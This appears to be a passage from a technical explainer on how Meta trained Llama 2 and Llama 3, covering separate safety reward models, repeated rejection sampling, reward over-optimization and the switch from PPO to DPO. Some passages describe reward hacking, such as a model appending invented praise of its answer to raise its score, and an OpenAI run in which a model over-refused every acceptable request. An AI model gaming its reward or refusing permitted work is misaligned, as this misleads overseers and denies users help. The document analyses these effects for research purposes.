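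For comparison, Dai and colleagues took the answers from the first round, asked crowdworkers for one overall preference per pair, and ran ordinary PPO. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. The crowdworkers agreed with one another 62% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety. When the researchers checked a tenth of the work, they approved less than 80% of the overall judgements and at least 90% of the separate ones.

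This supports asking annotators separate questions, which both Meta and Anthropic already did. It is weaker evidence on whether to train separate models on the answers. The two arms differed in the questions, the number of labels and the training method, and neither trained a single model on the separate judgements. The models were also small, and Anthropic's results suggest that small reward models have the most difficulty learning from mixed data.

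Dai and colleagues ran a cleaner test of how to combine the two models' scores. They kept both models but subtracted the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, trying seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable $\lambda$, with GPT-4 as the judge. They put Llama 2 among the methods whose balance developers must set by hand. That is fair, but Llama 2 used a threshold rather than a weighted sum, and they did not test that rule.

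*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) extended the comparison to several generations of Llama-based models. Models trained on separate preferences did significantly better than those trained on a single preference, but the two groups again differed in training method as well as data.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, by Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), compared a separate safety reward with a single reward model trained on both safety and helpfulness data. For the single model, the team added human safety comparisons to a much larger set of helpfulness comparisons. For the separate reward, they kept a reward model trained only on helpfulness and used a language model to check each answer against statements such as "contains judgmental language". They combined these checks into a safety score using a weighted sum, then added it to the helpfulness score. Team members then judged the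 answers without knowing which model had produced each one.

| Reward used in PPO | Answers free of disallowed content | Acceptable requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| One model, with human safety comparisons added | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness model plus separate rule-based score | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The separate score gave the best balance, but it came from a language model applying detailed rules, while the single model learned from human ratings. The data also mattered. In an earlier run, the model trained with human safety data refused every acceptable request in the test set because the comparisons had too few examples that ranked refusals of such requests low. The team had to repair the data before using it as a baseline. A failure like this is easy to blame on combining two aims in one model.

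Mu and colleagues at OpenAI also tried using only the safety score on safety-related prompts, much as Meta did on tagged ones. The resulting model refused acceptable requests slightly more often than one trained with both scores. This suggests a weakness in Meta's rule, though OpenAI's prompts and safety score differed from Meta's.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) provides similar evidence for using two judges. It used a moderation service to score answers to harmful prompts and a general preference model to score answers to harmless and ambiguous ones, much as Llama 2 used tags to help choose between its reward models. This balanced safety and refusals better than using the preference model for everything. However, the moderation service specializes in detecting harm, so the advantage may come from better safety judgements rather than from having two judges.

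*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) also used two scores but multiplied them on every safety-related prompt, so an entirely unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful answer earns little. In the earlier example, answer A would get 0.09 and answer B 0.42. Under Meta's rule, a bare refusal could earn the full reward on a tagged prompt if the safety model scored it highly, whereas multiplying the scores rewards the model for offering whatever safe help it can.

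These experiments are good evidence for judging safety separately, but weaker evidence for training a second network to do it. None of them compared one large reward model with two separate ones using the same labels and the same reinforcement learning method.

### Why Llama 3's single model does not settle the question

For Llama 3, Meta described one reward model "covering different capabilities". It also removed the margin from the loss, saying that the improvement had diminished as the data grew. That is plausible, since the gain had been small. Meta had also stopped training on the two weaker preference ratings. In the smaller of Llama 2's two sets of margins, the values for the two remaining ratings were 1 and 2/3, so the margin would have varied little between examples. Its removal from Llama 3 does not mean that it was useless for Llama 2.

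The move to one reward model is harder to interpret, because Meta published no comparison with the earlier design and also used the model differently. In Llama 2, the reward models supplied the reward for PPO. In Llama 3, Meta used the reward model to choose among sampled answers and help filter training data, and the final stage used DPO, which needs no reward score during training. Meta no longer had to merge two scores into a PPO reward, so one reason for Llama 2's design no longer applied.

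It is also unclear whether the single model took over the work of both earlier ones. "Different capabilities" could refer to skills such as coding and reasoning, and Meta's breakdown of the preference data has no category for safety. A further hint comes from *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which describes a helpfulness model trained on data very similar to that of the "primary" Llama 3 reward model, covering general conversation, instruction following and reasoning. The same project trained a separate, smaller safety model on adversarial prompts, with labels from expert annotators.

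## How did repeated rejection sampling work?

A reward model only scores answers, so Meta still needed a way to use the scores to improve the assistant. Its first method was rejection sampling. The assistant generated answers, the reward model selected from them, and Meta trained the assistant on the selected answers with ordinary SFT.

### The loop

A developer starts with an SFT model, a reward model $r$ and a collection of prompts, then does the following:

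1. For each prompt $x$, sample $K$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_K$ from the current model.
2. Score every answer with the current reward model.
3. Keep the answer with the highest score, $y^* = \arg\max_k r(x, y_k)$, and discard the others.
4. Fine-tune on the pairs $(x, y^*)$, using the SFT loss.
5. Ask annotators to compare answers from the new model.
6. Retrain the reward model on the old and new comparisons together.
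7. Return to step 1 with the new model and the new reward model.

Meta kept the best answer to each prompt, so every prompt stayed in the training data. A developer could also pool all the answers and keep those with the highest scores overall. In *Lecture 2* of the post-training course, Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each, where keeping the top five answers overall selects two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Pooling favours easy prompts because their answers tend to get high scores.

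Touvron and colleagues wrote that rejection sampling has more breadth than PPO but less depth. It tries $K$ answers to each prompt, where PPO tries one, but the same model writes all the answers in a round before any fine-tuning begins, so an improvement doesn't affect sampling until the next round. PPO updates the model after each batch and draws the next answers from the updated model. Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 answers each, and an iteration on the 70B model took about five and a half minutes. Repeating the rejection sampling loop makes the two methods more alike.

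### Llama 2's five versions

Meta trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, as new batches of comparisons arrived. Up to V4, it used only rejection sampling. After that, it ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling had produced, then sampled again. Each version started from the base model, so earlier versions influenced later ones mainly through the data they had helped create.

The team first compared candidate models using scores from its latest reward models, and saved human evaluation for major versions. Llama 2-Chat scored higher than ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. The reward models could have been biased towards a model trained to maximize their scores, so Meta also used GPT-4 as a judge. Llama 2-Chat's margin was smaller with GPT-4 judging, but its last version still won more than 60% of the time.

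Meta sampled answers only from the 70B model, then fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected ones. The smaller models could therefore learn from a stronger model without a sampling run of their own. Touvron and colleagues left the study of this effect for future work. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) offers some support from a similar experiment with a 2.7-billion-parameter model. That model's average reward reached 0.74 when it was trained on selected answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.21 when it was trained on its own.

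Through V3, Meta took training answers only from the immediately preceding version, so V3 learned from V2's samples alone. The models kept improving overall, but when the team read the outputs, they noticed that V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. Touvron and colleagues related this to forgetting, in which a neural network loses an ability while it trains on something else. If V2 seldom rhymed well, or if rhyme added little to the reward model's scores, the decline may have happened because few good rhymes reached V3's training data.

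From the next version on, Meta added the best samples from all earlier versions, including V1 and V2, to the training data. Touvron and colleagues wrote that this considerably improved performance and dealt with the problem. They gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much ability V3 had lost or how many old samples were needed to restore it.

Meta also had to keep adjusting the sampling temperature. Choosing the best of $K$ answers is useful only if the answers differ, and training on the chosen answers tends to make a model's later answers more alike. A higher temperature restores some variety. If the model gives one token a probability of 88% and the only alternative 12%, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.25 changes these to 83% and 17%. For a version of Llama 2-Chat trained with RLHF, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when Meta sampled 10 to 100 answers. Lambert gives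 0.7 to 1.0 as the usual range, so a developer who used a standard setting could have missed much of the benefit.

After V3, Meta also used sampling to fix forgetting within a conversation. Early versions told to answer as Napoleon, for example, dropped the role after a few turns. Meta attached the instruction to every user message and had the latest model write the replies. Meta then deleted the instruction from all but the first message and fine-tuned on the result, so that the model learned to keep following an instruction given only at the start. Touvron and colleagues called this method Ghost Attention and found that the model kept to such instructions for more than 20 turns.

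### How much does the best of K gain?

If the reward model's scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 answers scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 30 scores 2.04 above, and the best of 100 scores 2.51 above. Tripling the number of answers from 10 to 30 therefore adds 0.50 standard deviations, and more than tripling it again to 100 adds 0.47. The chance of drawing at least one answer from the top 1% of the model's answers by score is 10% with 10 answers, 26% with 30 and 63% with 100.

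Meta plotted the same quantities for up to 100 samples. The highest reward kept rising while the median stayed level, and Touvron and colleagues interpreted the gap between them as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answer. The normal distribution is only a convenient approximation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plotted scores for 8,192 answers to each of several prompts and found that they deviated from a normal distribution, particularly in the tails, where the best answers are.

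Repeating rejection sampling takes fewer samples to reach high scores than increasing $K$. If fine-tuning taught the model to write exactly the kind of answers that win a best-of-10 selection, each new answer would be as good as the best of 10 old ones, and the best of 10 new answers would be as good as the best of 100 old ones. A third round would match the best of 1,000 old answers, which is 3.24 standard deviations above the original mean. The three rounds would use 30 samples per prompt instead of 1,000.

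In practice, fine-tuning can fall well short of this. In a later revision of *RAFT*, Dong and colleagues started from a model with an average reward of 0.77. Choosing the best of eight answers from that model would have raised the average to 2.91. After 15 to 18 rounds of training on the best of eight answers, with an unchanged reward model, the final model averaged 2.18. Sampling 16 answers per prompt raised this to 2.25, and sampling 32 raised it to 2.33.

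Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, came closer to the ideal. They fine-tuned on the best answer and added a second loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\, p_i - p_j)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $p_i$ is the average log-probability that the model gives to its tokens. The loss is positive whenever the model finds a worse answer more likely than a better one, so the discarded answers also contribute to training. The starting model, Alpaca, averaged −1.18. Selecting the best of four of its answers gave −0.97, and the best trained model reached −0.96 without any selection.

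The evidence on whether rejection sampling beats PPO is mixed. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, Dong and colleagues got an average reward of 2.29 with their rejection sampling method and 2.08 with PPO. On an earlier task, completing film reviews in a positive tone, PPO reached 1.03 and their method only 0.43 at the same level of fluency. Dubois and colleagues had also found PPO clearly better. Meta's decision to use both was reasonable given how much the results varied by task.

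### Why can a higher score mean a worse answer?

These gains are all in the reward model's score, and true quality may rise less, because selection favours answers the reward model overrates as well as good ones. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, half of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality. The best-scoring of 10 answers is expected to be 1.09 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, compared with 1.54 if the score had no error.

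Under those assumptions, a larger $K$ never makes the answers worse. Quality falls only if the reward model makes more systematic errors, typically on answers unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after the extra text has stopped helping. In a cruder example, a model could raise its score by continuing past its answer with text in which an invented user called the answer harmless and helpful, so Yuan and colleagues cut off any such text before scoring.

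Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality rises and then falls. Enough human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. The researchers had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then selected the best of up to 60,000 answers by a smaller model's score and checked what the large model thought of the winner. Its score followed this formula:

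$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

$n$ is the number of answers, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly true quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimization reduces it. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha / (2\beta)$. The table uses invented values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, to show the shape of the curve, and again assumes normally distributed reward model scores.

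| Answers per prompt | Reward model's score for the winner, in standard deviations above the mean | Distance $d$ | True score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

In this example, the best of 1,000 responses is no better than the best of 30, although the reward model scores it far higher. Three ideal rounds of best-of-10 training would also go past the point where actual quality peaks if the reward model stayed the same, so repetition saves computation but doesn't protect against over-optimization.

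*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains the decline for problems that have a right answer. In its account, selection depends on whether the highest-scoring correct answers outscore the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose correct answers average a score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. With one of each, the correct answer scores higher 67% of the time. With 50 of each, the highest score averages about 3.2 among the correct answers and about 4.5 among the wrong ones, so the selected answer is usually wrong.

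Better reward models delay the decline. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and that more training data led to higher true scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tested between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the best true score selection could reach grew only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

Evidence also comes from human data. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They ran RLHF with one and used the other as a check. The two models' scores matched until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other.

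Anthropic and Meta both countered this by collecting new comparisons between rounds, and Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for PPO. If a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final true score rises by $\beta d \log k$. Most of the benefit comes from the first few rounds, since going from five rounds to six only raises $\log k$ from 1.61 to 1.79. Gao and colleagues calculated this benefit without testing it experimentally, and they assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round.

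Meta checked for over-optimization with a more general reward model trained on public preference data. Touvron and colleagues saw no divergence and suggested that the repeated updates might be preventing it. This explanation is plausible, but the check was limited because two reward models can share a bias, such as giving higher scores to long answers.

### Llama 3's six rounds

For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds, and rejection sampling became one of several sources of training data. In each round, Meta trained a reward model on all the preference data collected so far and used it to select answers. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on those answers and on synthetic and human-written examples, then applied DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that $K$, the number of answers sampled per prompt, was typically between 10 and 30. By the arithmetic above, that range gives most of the gain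 available from 100 samples with a tenth to a third of the sampling compute.

Meta usually generated answers with the best model from the previous round, but it could instead use the model that was best at a particular skill. Coding prompts went to a code expert, a branch of Llama 3 pretrained on another trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. The selected answers were therefore not always strictly on-policy, since a specialist could produce answers that the main model rarely would.

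In later rounds, Meta also added system prompts that asked for a particular tone, style or format. A reward model can choose only from the answers it is given, so if none of the 30 programs has useful comments, the chosen one won't either. A system prompt improves all the candidates at once. For code, Meta's prompts led to clearer variable names and better documentation.

For other languages, Meta chose temperatures at random between 0.2 and 1 in early rounds, but the model sometimes switched languages unnaturally at high temperatures, so the final round used 0.6. Before scoring, Meta also checked that each answer matched the prompt's language and script. For example, a Hindi question written in Latin letters should not get an answer in Devanagari. Llama 2-Chat had worked best at 1.2 to 1.3, which suggests that the best temperature depends on the model and the task.

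Sampling many answers to one prompt also saved memory, because the answers could share the stored computation for the prompt. This sharing, along with other improvements in memory management, more than doubled sampling speed.

Meta did not use rejection sampling for tool use because it had seen no gain on its tool benchmarks. The team did not explain the lack of gain. Annotators were already choosing or correcting the model's messages at every step of these conversations, so a reward model may have had less to add.

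### Which part was new?

Choosing the best of several answers was an established technique. Lambert names two earlier examples, Anthropic's 2022 assistant and WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. This selection improves the answer a person sees but does not change the model. Touvron and colleagues described training on the selected answers as going "one step further" than Anthropic had.

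Others had taken that step before. Touvron and colleagues cited a similar method from 2020, by a team that Scialom led. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues wrote comments on 100 summaries and had a model produce 20 revisions of each. They kept the revision whose numerical representation was most similar to the comment's, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results. Evaluators preferred the new model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. Scheurer and colleagues used no reward model and made only one pass.

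*RAFT* and *RRHF* both appeared in April 2023, three months before Llama 2, and are much closer to Meta's method. The first version of *RAFT* generated one answer to each prompt in a batch, kept the highest-scoring fraction of the batch, fine-tuned on it and repeated. *RRHF* sampled several answers to each prompt and also tried a second round. Human judges preferred the second-round model in 10 of 100 comparisons and called the other 90 ties. Neither team collected new human preferences between rounds.

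| Work | Trained on selected answers | Repeated the process | New human judgements between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | No, used PPO | Yes | Yes |
| Scheurer and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Dong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | Yes, with a ranking loss | Yes, one further round | No |
| Touvron and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Llama 2 combined two existing training methods: rejection sampling and repeated training with fresh human data, the second of which Anthropic had done with PPO. It did this in a 70B model with far more preference data, and published practical lessons about forgetting and temperature that appear only after several rounds. The fresh data was probably more important than the rejection sampling, as Anthropic's controlled comparison had suggested, and it was also harder for outsiders to copy. Lambert finds it puzzling that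 nobody has published a fully open reproduction of rejection sampling, and suspects that training a good reward model involves some subtle tricks.

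## Why did Meta move from PPO to DPO?

Meta used PPO for the last stage of Llama 2-Chat's training. For Llama 3, it ended each round with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers had published in May 2023. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers that annotators have already compared. A DPO run is almost as simple as an SFT run because it doesn't involve generating new answers or scoring them with a reward model.

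### From the PPO objective to the DPO loss

PPO looks for the model with the highest average reward after subtracting a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective. Researchers already knew what its best solution looks like:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

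Here $\pi^*$ is the best model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, usually the SFT model. The best model's probability for each answer is the original probability times a factor that grows with the answer's reward, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, the one whose reward is 0.1 higher ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other.

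This formula is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms and solved for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

An answer's reward therefore depends on how much more likely the best model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The usual loss for a reward model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the shared term cancels. Putting the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ turns an answer's log ratio into $d_\theta(y) = \log\,[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, and the DPO loss is

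$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[d_\theta(y_w) - d_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

This is the reward-model loss again, except that the assistant's own probabilities now supply the rewards.

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the chosen answer's log ratio is +2, which makes it 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected answer's is −3, which makes it about a twentieth as likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.3. Their difference is 0.5, which lowers the loss to 0.47.

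Each pair's influence on training is proportional to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong order. That probability is 50% at the start and 38% in this example. It would be 62% if the two log ratios were swapped, so training concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

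### What Meta changed

For Llama 3, Meta set $\beta$ to 0.1 and the learning rate to $10^{-5}$. It also changed the loss in two ways to make training more stable.

In one change to DPO, Meta excluded the special tokens in Llama 3's chat format from the loss. These tokens mark a message's source, destination and end. Both answers in a pair contain them, so DPO would otherwise train the model to make the same tokens more likely in one answer and less likely in the other. Meta suspected that this conflict was causing models to repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

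The other change dealt with a weakness in the loss, which depends only on the gap between the two log ratios. Log ratios of −5 and −10 also give a loss of 0.47, even though the chosen answer is less than a hundredth as likely as it was before training. To prevent this, Meta added the SFT loss on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2. If the SFT loss is summed over the whole answer, a fall of 5 in the answer's log-probability would add 1.0 to the total loss, far more than the 0.22 by which the DPO loss falls when the pair is separated. Meta found that the extra term also helped the model keep the desired formatting.

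A chosen answer does not always lose probability in this way. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tried a similar term when training a Llama model on mathematics with frequently refreshed answers. They saw no benefit and explained that the chosen answers were not becoming much less likely.

Meta also used mainly the latest batches of comparisons for DPO. Those batches came from the best models of the previous rounds, so the answers were closer to what the current model would write. An old comparison may involve two answers that the current model would almost never give, and learning to prefer one of them does little to improve the answers it does give.

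The choice of data probably mattered more than the exact loss. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with about 20 versions of DPO, five times each. None did significantly better than the original DPO on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. But Li did not test Meta's combination of changes, which were meant more to keep training stable than to raise scores.

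### Who used DPO before Meta?

Rafailov and colleagues had tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, on three tasks: writing positive film reviews, summarising posts and holding short dialogues. They found it at least as good as PPO, but the models were small and the tasks narrow by the standards of Llama 2, which came out two months later.

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, October 2023) was the first widely noticed test of DPO on a general assistant. The team, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, fine-tuned the open base model Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four models, scored by GPT-4. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

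Each Zephyr training run took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors, and the team bought no human annotation. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat scored 6.86. GPT-4 judged MT-Bench and had also supplied the preferences used to train Zephyr, which probably helped Zephyr. On AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 also judged, Llama 2-Chat was slightly ahead. Tunstall and colleagues noted that Zephyr was much weaker than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding, and they did not train it for safety.

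The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, then showed that DPO worked on larger models. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) describes its Tülu 2 models, which were versions of Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters. The team reported that DPO training was stable and left a comparison with PPO at that scale to future work. Mistral AI, a French company, also adopted DPO before Meta did, using it for its Mixtral-Instruct model.

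DPO is therefore the clearest case in the Llama 3 recipe of industry borrowing from academic research. Meta had contributed indirectly by releasing the Llama 2 weights, on which outsiders ran the largest of these early tests. It then used DPO at a larger scale, on a model almost six times the size of the largest Tülu 2, and collected new human comparisons in every round, whereas Zephyr had learned from a fixed set of answers written by other models.

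### How much evidence did Meta give?

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives one sentence of evidence for choosing DPO over PPO. Meta had tried PPO and similar methods, and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. Meta published no scores from this comparison and did not describe the PPO runs. The report's introduction also justifies the simple procedure on the grounds that more complex reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be "less stable and harder to scale".

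The claim about compute is plausible. The parameters of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit precision, and training needs more memory on top of that. PPO uses four networks, though not all of them need to be that large, and it generates new answers throughout training. DPO needs only the model and a frozen copy of it. Because DPO's answers are fixed, a developer can compute the frozen copy's probabilities in advance and then remove the copy from memory.

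*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a 13-billion-parameter model took three days with PPO, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model, compared with nine hours with DPO. The runs used either 128 or 256 chips, so the exact ratio of compute is uncertain. Generating answers took more than 95% of PPO's training time.

After moving to DPO, Meta still needed a reward model and many sampled answers for rejection sampling. But it could generate those answers in a separate job before training, whereas PPO has to alternate between generating answers and updating the model.

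### What did controlled comparisons find?

The claim that DPO performed better is harder to accept without figures, because two careful comparisons from the months before Meta's report favoured PPO.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) began with a theoretical objection to DPO. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives answer C, and the only comparison in the data prefers A to B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when B's probability is zero, regardless of how the model divides the remaining probability between A and C. A model that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time would therefore minimize the loss. PPO could not produce that model, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer the starting model never gives.

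They then compared the methods on dialogue, safety and programming. They also tried iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates new answers with the latest model and labels them using a reward model or, for programs, test cases.

| Test | Starting model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
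| Helpfulness in the safety test | −2.1 | −2.9 | −3.0 | +1.7 |
| Competitive programming problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The dialogue and safety results are for Llama 2 7B, and the programming results are for a 34B Code Llama model. Helpfulness is measured relative to the model that Dai and colleagues released with their Safe RLHF work.

The large gap between PPO and DPO on programming is limited evidence about DPO in general. After one pass through the data, the DPO model was writing meaningless fragments of code, so the run had collapsed. Its training pairs were correct and incorrect programs from an existing dataset, and these may have differed greatly from the programs the model itself wrote. PPO also had an unusually good reward, because Xu and colleagues could run each program against test cases. Meta's reward model for ordinary conversation was much less reliable.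 The dialogue result is a better guide to Meta's situation, and the gap there was small. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to iterative DPO's in 36 of 100 comparisons, preferred iterative DPO's in 28 and called the rest ties.

Ivison and colleagues tested a broader range of skills. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 and used five preference datasets, with up to 60,908 comparisons from each. For every dataset, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO, whose reward model was trained on the same comparisons. They averaged the results over 11 benchmarks.

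| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Overall | +0.7 |

PPO's overall lead over DPO was statistically significant but small. The quality of the preference data mattered more, since the DPO models' overall scores ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across five preference datasets.

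The instruction-following result fits Meta's claim better than it first appears. That category combines IFEval with two versions of AlpacaEval. The PPO models tended to do better on both versions of AlpacaEval, with an average lead of 3.4 points on the second, so they must have done worse on IFEval for the category to come out almost level. The gap on IFEval would be roughly 3 points or more if the three tests count equally. In one PPO run that Ivison and colleagues followed over three passes through its prompts, the AlpacaEval score kept rising, while the IFEval score peaked halfway through the first pass and then fell. If Meta had trained with PPO until its reward model scores or human ratings were high enough, it could easily have gone past that peak.

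These studies agree with Meta about compute and are consistent with its finding on IFEval, but they conflict with its broader claim that DPO performed better. Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model increased PPO's lead over DPO on the best dataset from 1.2 to 1.8 points, mostly because of gains in mathematics. Meta had far more preference data than these researchers and probably a better reward model, so one might have expected its PPO runs to do especially well.

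If Meta tuned PPO poorly, that could explain the conflict. In a basic setup with small batches, Xu and colleagues found that PPO lowered the share of introductory programming problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. They then normalised the estimates of how much better each answer was than expected, used larger batches and slowly updated the frozen copy to follow the trained model, which raised the share to 44.4%. A team that stopped at the basic setup would have concluded that PPO was harmful. Meta had experience with PPO from Llama 2, so poor tuning is not the obvious explanation, but readers can't rule it out from Meta's report.

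Scale is another possibility, as neither study trained an assistant larger than 34 billion parameters. Li found that the ranking of methods can change even between much smaller models. On GSM8K, plain SFT beat DPO by 5 points at 1.5 billion parameters but lost to it by 7 points at 7 billion. Results at 13 billion may therefore not hold at 405 billion. However, Li ran no online reinforcement learning above 1.5 billion parameters, so these results don't show whether PPO or DPO would do better at 405 billion.

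### Does fresh data account for the difference?

Meta also used DPO differently from how most researchers had tested it. Standard DPO is offline, meaning the model learns from a fixed set of answers. Meta replaced much of that set in each of six rounds, which helps with the problem Xu and colleagues identified. If the model starts giving answer C, annotators see C in the next round and can reject it.

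In Xu and colleagues' safety experiments, DPO on the existing dataset produced safe answers 71.8% of the time. Training on new answers from the model itself raised that to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) isolated the effect by changing only the training data between offline and online DPO. Online DPO, which learns from newly generated answers, was clearly better. *Tulu 3* (2024) also found that adding answers from the model about to be trained improved DPO's results.

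To measure how fresh training answers need to be, Lanchantin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated the answers. For comparison, they also used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that has no value function and compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt.

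| Method | Training steps between updates of the generating model | Accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | Never updated | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% |

The last four results are too close to tell apart, because each has a standard error of more than 1 point. Updating every 100 steps was as good as updating at every step, and both were clearly better than never updating. Lanchantin and colleagues found a similar pattern on ordinary user requests, where a reward model scored the answers.

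This is the best evidence that much of PPO's advantage over standard DPO comes from learning on fresh answers. It applies less directly to Llama 3, because Lanchantin and colleagues did not test PPO itself and refreshed their answers far more often than Meta could with six rounds of human annotation. Meta's method probably falls between their offline and semi-online versions. Rejection sampling may have made up some of the difference, because each model had already learned from the best of its predecessors' answers before DPO began.

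Training on fresh answers does not always help. *CroCo* (2026) compared offline and online DPO on Danish tasks with EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages. Offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of where it started. The researchers attributed this to the online model continually learning to exploit the errors of a fixed reward model. With DPO, Meta was less exposed to this problem because people judged the new answers in each round. PPO is more exposed because each run optimises against one reward model throughout, which could have contributed to Meta's poor results with it.

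Fresh data can therefore explain why DPO was competitive at Meta, but not why it would be better than PPO. Xu and colleagues found that iterative DPO still trailed PPO on dialogue, helpfulness and programming, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO only matched GRPO. None of these researchers collected new human comparisons between rounds for both methods, which would come closest to Meta's situation.

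### The case for simplicity

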